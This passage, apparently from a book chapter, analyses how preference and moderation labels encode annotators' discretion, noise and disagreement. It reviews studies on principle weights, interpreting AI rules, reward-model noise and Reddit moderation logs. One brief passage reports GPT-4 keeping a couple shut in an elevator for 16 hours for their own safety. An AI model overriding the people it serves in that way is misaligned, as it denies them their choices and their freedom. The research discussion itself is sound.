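The two theories imply different ways of learning from labels. Suppose Ana removes the joke about the stolen bicycle, and Ben keeps a very similar one. On Hart's view, the forum had no norm about such jokes until a moderator chose, so neither made a mistake. The labels aren't evidence of what the founders intended, because the founders had no intention about such cases. If the founders authorised the moderators to fill these gaps, a model can treat the rulings as precedents, but when precedents clash, somebody with authority has to pick one. Averaging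 Ana's and Ben's rulings gives a 50% chance of removal, which neither moderator would defend.

On Dworkin's view, Ana or Ben has misjudged how much the forum's principles weigh. Their labels are imperfect evidence of weights that already exist, so a developer should pool many labels, estimate the weights and apply them to new posts. The developer could even use the model to overrule a moderator whose decision doesn't fit the weights that explain the other decisions.

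We can't tell from the log whether Hart or Dworkin is right. If weights estimated from old rulings predicted new ones, that would fit both theories, because Hart also expected judges to reason from shared standards. Moderators who had merely fallen into the same habits would be just as predictable. On either theory, the developer needs to know which cases the principles settled and how people chose in the others.

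### Measuring how annotators weigh principles

Buyl and colleagues designed measures of this discretion for annotators who choose between two answers. For each principle on a list, they ask which answer follows it better, if either does. There is *consensus* if at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either.

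When the principles agree (consensus), the annotator has nothing to decide. When they conflict, the annotator has to put one principle ahead of another. When they favor no option (indifference), the annotator may choose based on a preference for short sentences, or arbitrarily.

Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of answers for the bicycle forum's repair chatbot, and the founders' three principles are that answers should be useful, safe and friendly. In one pair, answer A explains how to straighten a bent fork at home, which is useful, and answer B tells the rider to take it to a shop, which is safe.

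| Number of pairs | Useful | Safe | Friendly | Annotator chose A | Annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | A | Neither | 34 | 6 |
| 40 | Neither | Neither | Neither | 23 | 17 |
| 6 | A | B | Neither | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | A | Neither | B | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Neither | A | B | 4 | 1 |

There is consensus in 40 pairs, indifference in 40 and conflict in 20. *Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the answer that the principles opposed. Here it is 6 out of 40, or 15%.

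*Principle supremacy* is how often the annotator sides with one principle when it conflicts with another. The annotator favors safe over useful in 4 of 6 conflicts (67%), useful over friendly in 6 of 9 (67%), and safe over friendly in 4 of 5 (80%).

Buyl and colleagues then summarise these results by giving each principle a *priority weight* w, in the same way that chess players have ratings. The weights go into the Bradley-Terry formula, with principles competing instead of answers:

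P(annotator sides with c over d) = sigmoid(w(c) − w(d))

If friendly has a weight of 0, useful gets ln(2), or about 0.69, and safe gets ln(4), or about 1.39. These weights reproduce all three percentages exactly. Weights seldom fit real data exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the ones that make the observed choices most probable. A principle that wins all its conflicts gets an infinite weight.

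Buyl and colleagues compare two annotators by ranking the principles by weight for each and calculating the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings order differently. They call this share *discretion discrepancy*. Suppose the annotator ranks safe first, useful second and friendly third, while a reward model ranks safe first, friendly second and useful third. The rankings differ only on useful and friendly, which is one pair out of three, or 33%. A random ranking would score 50% on average.

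These measures leave out how much is at stake. An answer that is slightly less friendly and one that insults the rider each count as one loss for friendliness. Dworkin's judges would care about the difference, and so would most annotators. An annotator who is perfectly consistent about when safety should give way might therefore look like one who chooses at random, siding with safety 67% of the time. The discrepancy score also leaves out the size of the gaps between weights. A reward model that put safety first in 99% of conflicts would score 0% as long as its ranking matched the annotator's.

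### What two sets of human choices show

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the test portions of two public data sets. They took 2,354 pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released, and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which annotators ranked answers for helpfulness and safety. Their principles were the 21 starting statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The statements include "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and "The AI should be obedient to the user". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair, if either, each principle favoured.

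Principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs of answers. More than half of the time, each principle taken alone favoured neither answer. When principles conflicted, no principle prevailed every time. The HH-RLHF annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

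Buyl and colleagues are troubled that free speech, a fundamental right, ranked so low. Annotators who cared a great deal about citizens' free speech could still have produced this ranking, because the statement tested tells a chatbot not to censor "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", and this part of HH-RLHF was about avoiding harm.

The researchers also trained reward models on each data set and used those models to train two small chatbots, built on Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They then asked these chatbots and three commercial or openly released models to pick the better answer in each pair.

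| Who chose | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with humans, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with humans, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 before training | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 after training | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
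| Mistral before training | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral after training | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models came close to the humans on both measures. They were somewhat less arbitrary, perhaps because training averages out some of the annotators' careless choices. The trained chatbots were much further from the humans, and Buyl and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may fail to pass on the annotators' priorities.

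The results give only weak support for that suggestion. Training barely changed either chatbot's scores, so most of the gap was there beforehand. Reinforcement learning also trains a chatbot to write answers, while the researchers tested how well it chose between two answers written by other models. A chatbot could write in line with the annotators' priorities and still be a bad judge. Llama-3 went against the consensus on HH-RLHF about two-thirds of the time, worse than chance, which suggests that it handled the question badly. The paper's text describes both small models as opposing the consensus more than half the time, but Mistral did so only on PKU-SafeRLHF.

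All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors are much more capable. The table therefore describes a past generation, but the measures would work just as well on new models.

### Whose principles and whose judgment

Humans went against a consensus in 28.9% of cases, but the annotators had never agreed to the 21 principles. Anthropic largely let its workers rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. The PKU-SafeRLHF annotators worked with 19 categories of harm, and when ranking for safety they had to put an answer that was safe in all of them above an unsafe one. "Arbitrary" here means only that a choice doesn't fit a list the researchers chose afterwards.

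In the bicycle example, the annotator may have had a good reason for her six choices against the consensus. Perhaps she chose much shorter answers because she thinks a rider with greasy hands wants one. If the founders add "be brief" to their list, the six pairs become conflicts and her arbitrariness falls to zero. Adding a principle can turn consensus into conflict but can never remove a conflict, because the two principles that disagreed are still on the list. The 15 to 20% is therefore a minimum for any longer list that includes the same 21 principles, as long as the judge's verdicts on them don't change.

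GPT-4o also has to use discretion to reach its verdicts. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user insists that companies shouldn't hire mentally ill people because they are unreliable. In one answer, the assistant asks whether a person should be reliable in a job. In the other, it says that hiring people with untreated mental health problems for certain jobs is a bad idea. GPT-4o picked the first answer on avoiding harm, but picked neither on human equality or support for marginalised groups. Another reader could easily pick the first answer on those two principles as well, which would change how often each of them appeared to win.

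A rough calculation shows how much the judge's errors could matter. Suppose GPT-4o identifies the wrong answer as the consensus choice in a share g of consensus pairs, and annotators really depart from the correct consensus in a share h, independently of those errors. The measured arbitrariness m is then

m = h(1 − g) + g(1 − h)

With m at 28.9%, h is about 24% if the judge is wrong 10% of the time and about 15% if the judge is wrong 20% of the time. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness of under 1% doesn't measure g, because it compares the model's choices with its own verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 provide a somewhat better check. When they expressed a preference on HH-RLHF, they opposed GPT-4o's consensus 9% and 16% of the time, much less often than the humans did, so the consensus wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o. But models trained on similar text can share mistakes, and both were answering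 a general question about which answer was better.

The results would be more informative if annotators saw the principles before they started and could mark which ones mattered to each choice, and if several people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. Someone who knew the principles would then have to explain any departure from consensus.

### Borrowing from statutory interpretation

Some developers use a written list of principles from the start. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model does much of the annotators' work. It compares two answers under a principle drawn at random from the list, and its choices help to train another model. When principles conflict, the outcome depends on which one is drawn. If three principles favour answer A and one favours answer B, A will win about three-quarters of the draws that pick one of these four. The number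 of similar principles on the list therefore acts as a weight, even if nobody intended it.

Even a single principle can have several reasonable readings. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. In 2024 they asked GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In the imagined scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept them shut in the elevator for their own safety and still hadn't opened the doors 16 hours into the scenario.

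Courts also have to choose between readings, and lawyers have developed ways to narrow the choice. Judges who follow *textualism* use the ordinary meaning of the words, while those who follow *purposivism* consider what problem the law was meant to solve. More specific guidelines, called *canons*, cover recurring puzzles. Under one canon, a list implies the exclusion of whatever is not on it. Under another, every word should add something to the meaning. Legislatures and government agencies can also rewrite a vague rule. He et al. tried both remedies, guidelines for interpretation and rewriting, on AI rules.

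Researchers turned 56 of the principles Anthropic had published for its model Claude into rules beginning "Your response must". Five openly available language models judged whether chatbot answers from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, about the rule that answers must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so the models may have disagreed about whether an answer that never mentions it can comply.

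The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97. For the five rules with the most disagreement, the panel judged 5,000 conversations, first without guidance and then under each of 12 instructions based on textualism, purposivism and ten canons.

| Answers must ... | No instruction | Instruction with least disagreement | Instruction with most disagreement |
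|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but no single one worked best for every rule. The instruction to read a rule by its purpose reduced disagreement from 0.59 to 0.40 for the rule on assumptions, but slightly increased it for the rule on human control. Part of the improvement may have come from a warning that rules can be ambiguous, rather than from the instructions themselves, because only the prompts with an instruction included that warning. A prompt with only the warning would have separated the two effects.

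To test rewriting, He and colleagues ran one model under each of the same 12 instructions to form a panel of 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules the panel disagreed on most. In one version, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original text. On 5,000 new conversations, the selected rewrites cut average disagreement from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

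### When everyone agrees on the wrong reading

A developer has good reason to want consistency. If every post has a correct answer and two moderators disagree on 40% of posts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 20%. Making them agree removes that minimum, but they may still agree on wrong answers.

In the experiment with reading instructions, telling the panel to stick to the literal words of the rule about assumptions reduced disagreement from 0.59 to 0.47, and telling it to follow its purpose reduced disagreement to 0.40. But the two instructions can lead the same model to opposite verdicts on the same conversation. A developer who looked only at disagreement would choose the purposive reading without any evidence that the rule's author had wanted it.

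Rewriting can go wrong in the same way. One original rule said answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The selected rewrite says they must not "promote or condone" these things, which cut disagreement from 0.27 to 0.03. Interpreters could disagree about whether a neutral history of the slave trade complied with the original, but it plainly complies with the rewrite, which drops the duty to take a stand. He et al. had seven people check the rewrites for changes in meaning, and most thought this one mostly preserved the original. Whether the missing duty matters depends on what whoever wrote the rule wanted, and those seven people had no special way of knowing that.

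They did catch a more obvious failure. A version of the method that used prompts without the extra training turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every answer include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The method favours wordings that interpreters apply consistently, and interpreters can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song.

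He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments need not match the rulemaker's intent. They also note that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule vague on purpose so that it can cover unforeseen situations. The bicycle forum's founders may have left "off-topic" undefined because they trusted the moderators to recognise when a joke would help. If so, they intended the discretion, and a rewrite that removes it departs from their norm even if everyone agrees on the new wording.

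Courts can look for a law's purpose in committee reports and earlier drafts, but He and colleagues point out that AI principles usually have no such record. The founders could create one by writing down why they adopted a rule and deciding some difficult examples themselves. Suppose they rule on 100 posts and withhold their decisions from the model that rewrites the rule. Under the old wording, the judges are unanimous on 60 posts, and their majority matches the founders on 80. Under a new wording, the judges are unanimous on 98, but their majority matches the founders on only 70. The founders should reject the new wording, even though it almost eliminates disagreement among the judges.

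## Annotators whose answers change

Several judges can agree on the wrong reading of a rule, and a single judge may also decide the same case differently at different times. Suppose Ana removes a pun about chain grease from the bicycle forum late on a Friday. Three weeks later the software puts the same pun in her queue, and she keeps it. If the founders' intention covers such puns, one of her two decisions went against it. Someone reading a log of only the first decision couldn't tell that her answer had changed.

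A reversal like this may be noise, which is easy to confuse with stable disagreement between moderators if nobody judges a case twice. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that people reason in a circle when they take varied labels as a sign that a task is subjective, then use its subjectivity to decide how much of the variation is legitimate. Having moderators judge the same cases again can avoid this circularity, because a difference of opinion should persist, while a slip usually won't.

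Ana may change an answer because she has since learned that the founders like puns, so a changed answer isn't always noise. Suppose she judges 100 old posts again and reverses 20 decisions. If noise is the only cause, about as many should go from "removed" to "kept" as the other way. A split of 18 to 2 would suggest that her standard has changed.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and only 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight. If an annotator has a settled preference but records the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2. This estimate of the error rate is rough, because the group was small and people could also answer "about the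 same".

Annotators' answers are steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of answers on five-point scales, then saw some pairs again in reversed order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. A developer therefore has to measure the error rate on the task at hand instead of reusing one from another project.

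### Difficulty, tendency and situation

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a standard model from survey research and psychological testing to labels. They give each judgment a score that determines the chance of a correct label:

score = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here i is the annotator, j the item and t the occasion. The term μ stands for the item's true label, β for the item's difficulty, ρ for the annotator's stable tendencies, and σ for the situation, such as tiredness or a noisy room. An S-shaped function turns the score into a probability.

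Suppose an ordinary post has a score of 2, which gives an 88% chance of a correct label. A subtle pun lowers the score by 1.5, and the chance falls to 62%. Ben habitually skims, which lowers the score by another point and the chance to 38%. On an evening when he is tired, the score drops one more point and the chance falls to 18%. If Ben judged the pun again, it would still be subtle and he would still skim, so only his tiredness and the randomness that remains at any score would be different.

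This version assumes that each post has one correct label. Chew and colleagues extend it by giving each annotator a personal truth, μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j), where δ is a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. If Ben reads puns carefully and thinks they are on-topic, his difference from Ana belongs in δ. If he shares her view but overlooks puns because he skims, it belongs in ρ. One round of labels can't distinguish these cases, but asking Ben to review his decision might, since he would probably withdraw it if he had overlooked the pun but stand by it if he thinks puns are on-topic.

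### Mistakes and defensible alternatives

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used that second look to build a data set. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it.

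In one pair, the first text gives the price of a newspaper preprint as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second is the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither", because knowing the lowest price doesn't tell you the highest. One answered "true" and another "false", and both later rejected their reasoning. Two colleagues still accepted the argument for "false", so a label can seem defensible to others even after the annotator who chose it has abandoned it.

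Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That count must include rejected explanations for labels that survived, since 129 labels can't be spread over 188 items. Removing the errors reduced the average number of distinct labels per item from 1.76 to 1.5. It also raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, from 0.35 to 0.50. Mistakes therefore caused some of the disagreement, but a good deal remained without them. Ordinary data would probably contain less disagreement, because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had labelled in more than one way.

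In the second round, annotators judged explanations instead of answering the original question again. They had just read their colleagues' arguments, so some may have changed their minds for good reasons. The procedure is also slow, taking each annotator about 41 hours for 500 items. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models can write and check the explanations instead.

Chew and colleagues applied their model to this data set under both notions of truth. First they counted a label as an error if it differed from the one whose explanations won the most approval. Errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). Items with more than one accepted label had about nine times the odds of error, partly because this definition counts anyone who picks the less popular of two accepted labels as wrong.

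Next they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Differences between items almost vanished (0.05), while differences between annotators grew to 1.19. A typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own labels, and one a standard deviation above average would reject about 21%. Annotators were also less likely to take back labels on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement on this task mostly reflects stable differences between people.

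They also found that annotators varied widely in how readily they accepted explanations (1.08), but very little in how often others accepted theirs (0.13). Those with many "errors" may therefore simply have been stricter judges of everyone, including themselves. With only four annotators, it is hard to say more. The data also don't measure noise directly, because nobody labelled an item twice. Chew and colleagues report variation between two "trials", but these are two ways of scoring the same label.

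### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Suppose a share p of annotators truly prefer answer A to answer B, and each recorded choice flips with probability e. The share of records that favour A is then

observed = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still has the higher score. As long as e is below one half, random flips move every share closer to 0.5 but not past it.

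| True share preferring A | Observed share when e = 0.2 | True score gap | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The strongest preferences shrink the most, because no observed share can exceed 0.8 here and so no directly learned gap can exceed 1.39. If B is a rude answer in the 0.9 case and tells the rider to disconnect the front brake in the 0.99 case, the reward model will penalise the dangerous advice only slightly more than the rudeness. A developer who knows e can correct for this, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, but must estimate e from something like a repeat test.

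Flips can also distort trade-offs if they are more common in some comparisons than in others. Say 90% of annotators prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and 75% prefer short answers to long ones. The true gaps are 2.20 and 1.10. If safety labels flip 30% of the time because the danger is hard to spot, and length labels never flip, the learned gaps are 0.66 and 1.10. A reward model that adds the two qualities together can then choose a short, unsafe answer over a long, safe one if the data rarely compare such answers directly.

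In practice, annotators probably reverse some judgments more often than others. In the three-day repeat test, they reversed slight preferences more often. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in HelpSteer3, a public preference data set. When several annotators agreed on the better answer, another annotator was more likely to choose it too if the group's preference was strong. But that test compares different people, so its result mixes noise in individual answers with disagreement between annotators.

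Errors that mostly favor one answer can reverse which answer the majority appears to prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators would prefer a plain, correct answer to a confident, wrong one if they read carefully. When they hurry, 40% of those annotators choose the confident answer by mistake, while only 5% of the others mistakenly choose the correct one. The correct answer's observed share is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 38%.

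### Answers without an opinion behind them

The flip formula assumes that annotators have true preferences, which they sometimes report wrongly. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) disputes this assumption, drawing on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Converse used the term *non-attitudes* for answers that people give because somebody asked, without having an opinion.

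Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar cases in PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot replies. They found 44 in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
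| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact: the task or its execution failed | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | 1 | Agreement with a claim about leaders of insurrections scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

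These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected cases in which scores had changed. They also relied heavily on a reply's content to sort the changes, treating a change as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference about the reply. They therefore put every inconsistently scored greeting in that category, but someone who has just read a warmer greeting may have a reason to give a plain one a lower score.

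Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting new data by checking whether answers stay the same over time, under equivalent wordings, when the options are reordered, and across items that involve the same value. Changes over time suggest non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording using an existing data set. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people, who each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that they judged equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron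 controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. That looks like a reaction to wording, though the person could also have misunderstood one of the two technical requests.

### Who gets filtered out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

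The 18.6% figure appears to combine the effects of two different filters. In their simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues drew groups of five annotators and took a majority vote on each of 150 prompts. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the result for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or just under 19%. Removing the less consistent annotators therefore changed the result for only about 11% of prompts.

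Ghafouri and colleagues also use "inconsistent" in a special sense. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in that person's ratings of randomly chosen prompts. Someone with a high ratio counts as inconsistent, but the prompts in a theme differ from each other and may deserve different ratings.

This measure could remove the bicycle forum's best moderator. Suppose Carla deletes every joke, while Ana deletes jokes that bury advice and keeps those posted after the problem is solved. The filter would keep Carla because her decisions about jokes never vary, while Ana's vary a lot. But Ana is following the founders' intention, and she might repeat every decision if she saw the posts again. Such a filter can select for people with simple views and make the labels harsher, which would also fit the 13-point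 difference in PluriHarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. This is some evidence that the filter doesn't mainly exclude a particular group, but it could still exclude people with complicated views, who needn't share a demographic profile. Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm judgments better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators, which is a reason to keep varied ratings. Pure noise couldn't produce that gain, although some of the gain could come from people using higher or lower parts of the scale.

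Filtering on repeats of the same item is safer, since it would spare Ana. Even then, someone who chooses answer A three times out of four may firmly prefer A and answer by mistake a quarter of the time, or may be torn between two good answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on the weak preference of a torn annotator. Correcting that preference for random flips with e at 0.25 would turn 75% into 100%, making her look certain when she isn't. Asking annotators how sure they are, or why they chose A, would help to distinguish the two cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency makes reward models better.

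### How a data set gets a noise rate

Most public preference data sets contain few repeated judgments, so researchers estimate noise in other ways. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published these figures:

| Data set | Who labelled it | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
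| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares recorded labels with a classifier's predictions for examples it didn't train on. The tool flags a label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one. The estimated noise is the share of examples flagged.

This number rises when labels are hard to predict, whatever the reason. If a classifier can do no better than guess between two equally common labels, about half of the labels will contradict it, and SHP's 47.8% is close to that. The label format may also matter. Pan and colleagues' method scores one answer at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers a person preferred. If the estimate treats winners as good and losers as bad, a mediocre answer will count as good when paired with a terrible one and bad when paired with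 a good one, and the tool will flag some correct choices.

A low rate can also be misleading. Pan and colleagues reduced PKU-SafeRLHF's harm-severity ratings to two categories, which may be easy to predict from the text. Annotators who all make the same predictable mistake would also produce a low rate. The two measures do rank these data sets in the same order, since HH-RLHF's annotators went against a consensus of principles about twice as often as PKU-SafeRLHF's. But neither measure involves asking anyone the same question twice.

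Another estimate comes from disagreement between annotators. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference data sets with several annotators per example. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. This method can't detect errors that every annotator makes, and it needs more than one label per example.

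Flagging surprising labels is especially risky when a rule has exceptions. Suppose the forum's log contains 1,000 jokes. Moderators removed 950 and deliberately kept 50 that comforted members whose bicycles had been stolen, as the founders would have wanted. A classifier that is given only the joke, without its thread, predicts removal every time. The tool could then flag all 50 and report 5% noise, though none of the labels are wrong. If the developer deletes the flagged examples, the next model will learn a ban without exceptions. But if moderators had wrongly removed every post containing the word "mod", the classifier would predict those removals and the tool would flag none of them.

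Pan and colleagues base their training method on the stated assumption that texts with similar meanings should receive similar scores. The method uses Cleanlab to estimate how much of the data is noisy, then leaves out that share, choosing examples whose labels clash with those of similar texts. It performed well when they flipped labels at random, but randomly flipped labels usually do clash with those of similar texts. Those tests therefore don't show how the method would treat a principled exception.

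VariErr allows a more direct check, because its annotators identified their own errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the labels by how suspicious they looked. GPT-4, a 2023 model that could also read the explanations, did best among the automatic methods, but only 46 of its top 100 were errors. At least 43 of the others were valid labels for items with more than one acceptable answer. Two methods that relied on how a smaller model learned each label found 18 to 24 errors in their top 100, compared with about 15 for random guessing. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should still have someone read the flagged examples before deleting them.

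### What repetition cannot reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing annotators' consistency by repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful people. If an annotator's true rate of agreement with herself is 80%, her measured rate over 20 repeats could easily be anywhere from 65 to 95%.

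An annotator can score perfectly on repeat tests and still misunderstand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who must rate how "helpful" an answer is. One takes this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each may give the same ratings a month later, so all three will pass repeat tests, and the developer will combine ratings that answer three different questions. Developers can uncover this by interviewing annotators or by looking for specific items on which otherwise similar groups of annotators disagree.

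When the annotator is a language model, repetition is even less informative. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that better generation settings may reduce a model's random errors. A developer can often make a model give the same label every time, but the model will then repeat its misreadings just as consistently.

Ben might have read "off-topic" as "rude" since his first day. Most of the off-topic posts he sees are also rude, so he usually removes what the founders want removed, and he would do the same next month. The developer could check by showing him a polite post about football, which he would keep every time if he reads the rule that way.

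## Moderators who apply the same rules differently

If Ben always keeps the polite football post and Ana always removes it, they have a stable disagreement, even though they apply the same rules.

Ana and Ben may know different facts. Suppose a member posts a pun about chain grease. Ana sees it alone in the moderation queue, while Ben has read the thread and knows that the member had just solved the problem. Showing Ana the thread might end the disagreement. They may also read the rule differently, with Ana taking "off-topic" to mean "not about this thread's question" and Ben taking it to mean "not about bicycles". The founders could settle that by defining the term. But Ana may think the forum is mainly for repair advice, while Ben thinks it is mainly for socializing. They could then read the same thread, accept the same definition, and still decide borderline posts differently.

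These causes can interact. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, points out that the same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another.

### Disputes in Reddit's moderation logs

Reddit communities can invite an account that publishes their moderators' actions. For *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues collected five years of these logs from 24 subreddits. In the logs, 783 people and 67 bots took about 4.3 million actions to approve or remove 3.7 million comments. A comment counts as disputed if at least two moderators took opposing actions on it, such as one removing it and another restoring it.

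Disputed comments account for 13.5% of the actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but every disputed comment involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the comments were disputed.

Most of these disputes were between a bot and a human moderator. In 87% of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those the human approved what the bot had just removed. One filter for racist terms removed a comment whose author jokingly called himself a "europoor". Another matched "tren" inside "entrenched" and removed the comment under a ban on transgender topics. The moderators who restored these comments were correcting a crude tool, so these reversals aren't evidence that moderators disagree about standards.

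Only 8% of the sequences began and ended with a human. The paper also reports that disputes without any bot account for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, which is hard to reconcile with that 8%. If each sequence is one comment, human-only disputes would have to average more than 27 actions.

Moderators or bots gave usable reasons for 594,000 of the comments. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed comments but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed comments), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputed comments. Brigading is when members of one community arrive in another to sway a discussion. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed comments and almost no undisputed ones. Moderators seldom disputed removals for spam or formatting. Recognising trolling requires a moderator to guess the author's intention, while checking the length of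 a title does not. Bad keyword filters probably caused some of the disputes over hate speech, though.

These rates may not apply to a small bicycle forum. The subreddits volunteered to publish their logs, and many are political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The researchers also chose communities with at least 250 disputed cases ending each way. They excluded actions after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in case language models had changed how people moderate.

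### Whether the last action is the right one

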